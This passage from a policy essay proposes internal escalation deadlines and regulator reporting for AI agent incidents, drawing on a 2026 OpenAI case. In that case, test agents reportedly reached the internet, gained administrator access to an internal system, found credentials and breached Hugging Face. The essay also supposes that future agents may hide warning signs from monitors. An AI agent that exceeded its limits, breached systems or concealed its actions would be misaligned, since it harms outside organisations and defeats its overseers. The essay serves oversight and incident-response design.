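Developers have good reasons to keep some problems quiet for a while. If a model has found a flaw in another organisation's website, announcing it publicly too early could lead criminals to it before the owner can fix it. An unreleased model may also be a valuable trade secret.

These arguments concern disclosure to outsiders. A rule that an engineer must inform one senior colleague within a day reveals nothing to competitors or criminals. The practical difficulty is access, since OpenAI lets only people with a legitimate need to know handle employees' concerns. The person receiving warnings would need clearance for every project, including the most secret, or staff on the secret projects would have nobody to tell.

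Internal deadlines also can't stop leaders from keeping an incident secret. If OpenAI's leaders kept quiet about the German wiki, as unnamed employees alleged, internal escalation had worked but the public still wasn't told. Johnston's demand for wider disclosure laws addresses that failure.

### Agents that act faster than people

Participants at a federal workshop in May 2026 warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The Hugging Face breach supports this warning, since Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. A 72-hour deadline that started with the break-in would have expired long after most of the damage was done.

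Only automatic controls can deal with that stage. The federal practices call for shutdown policies that also apply when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. A developer that worked on reporting procedures instead of these controls would have its priorities wrong.

But the warning signs before the breach developed slowly. Exame's *'Deveríamos ter agido antes', diz OpenAI sobre invasão* (2026) reports that, after reaching the internet, the agents took until 26 June to gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI system and until 10 July to find working Hugging Face credentials. So people had weeks to compare observations and decide whether to continue testing.

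One case is not enough to establish that future incidents will give as much notice. With more capable agents, damage may follow the first sign within days instead of weeks, and the agents may hide that sign. These possibilities are a reason to set the first internal deadline in hours and to review it often. They would justify abandoning human escalation only if automated monitors caught nearly everything that employees notice, and OpenAI's experience in May gives no reason to expect that.

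### An illustrative design

The following scheme only illustrates how the parts could fit together. Its time limits are judgements, since no study has measured the best length for any of them. All are in calendar days because agents work at weekends.

The scheme would apply when an employee or contractor sees an AI agent cross, or nearly cross, a limit its operator has set. The dates show what would have happened at OpenAI under the scheme.

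| Step | Limit | If noticed on 26 May | If noticed on 31 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee tells a named person who can stop the activity | 24 hours from first awareness | 27 May | 1 June |
| The named person decides whether to continue, restrict or stop it | 48 hours from hearing | 29 May | 3 June |
| Engineers finish evaluating, or send the board's safety committee an interim report | 14 days from first awareness | 9 June | 14 June |
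| The regulator receives a report, even if the evaluation is unfinished | 30 days from first awareness | 25 June | 30 June |

The employee's report would need only a few lines on what happened, when, and on which system. She would not have to judge how dangerous the activity was, but if it looked dangerous and was still going on, she would phone at once. The named person should not be responsible for the model's release date, and should have a deputy for nights and holidays. If neither decided within the 48 hours, the activity would pause.

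The 30-day limit is the backstop. If the company concluded earlier that it had a serious incident, it would have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of that conclusion. If a case was still open at 30 days, the company would have to report it then and send an update every 14 days until it finished investigating. It would not have to report cases it had closed as harmless. A company might be tempted to close difficult cases on day 29, so the regulator would need to inspect a sample of closed cases and their logs.

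Employees who reported honestly would be safe from discipline, even if they had caused the problem or missed the 24-hour deadline by mistake. Those who deliberately hid a warning would not be protected. Staff could also report anonymously, or go directly to the board's committee if the named person was involved in the problem.

Suppose a developer received 200 such reports a year and the named person spent two hours on each. That would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If one report in 20 led to a two-day pause, the company would pause ten activities a year, for 20 days in total. These figures are invented, but the pauses would probably cost more than the paperwork, particularly if they stopped a large training run close to a release.

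At OpenAI, every time limit would have expired before the tests resumed on 7 July. The named person might have looked at the May observation and let the evaluation continue, as others did. Even so, the June alert would have reached somebody who already knew about the message board, and the board of directors' safety committee would have received at least an interim report.

### Leaving the timing to companies

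The obvious alternative to a deadline is OpenAI's voluntary framework, which lets any employee flag misalignment but sets no timetable for complex cases. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, investigators consider what is still unknown and whether the behaviour affected anyone outside the company.

For the late-May observation, the framework would have given the team somewhere to send its warning, but it would not have set a deadline for sending it or required anyone to pause the tests while considering it. The illustrative scheme requires both the deadline and the pause, though it would interrupt work more often.

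Companies can, however, act much faster than governments. OpenAI published its framework in September 2026, within two weeks of promising it, while the NRC took more than two and a half years to turn its 1988 proposal into the present nuclear time limits. A developer can also shorten a time limit as soon as a new model makes the old limit unsafe. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that the company had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions and should have consulted more people, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

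A company can waive a voluntary limit when it is most inconvenient, which is likely to be just before a release. A careful developer also loses time by pausing while its competitors carry on. Outsiders have trouble checking whether a developer kept its own rules. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that groups such as METR depend on the developers they investigate for continued access. A regulator with a legal right to the logs would not depend on developers in this way.

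Lawmakers could set some deadlines in law and leave others to developers. Each developer could set its own limits for the employee's report and the named person's decision, provided that it publishes them and keeps dated records. Developers know their own systems, and a limit that suits a training run may be wrong for a chatbot. The case for setting the backstop in law is stronger, because a company that does not want to report has an incentive to extend it.
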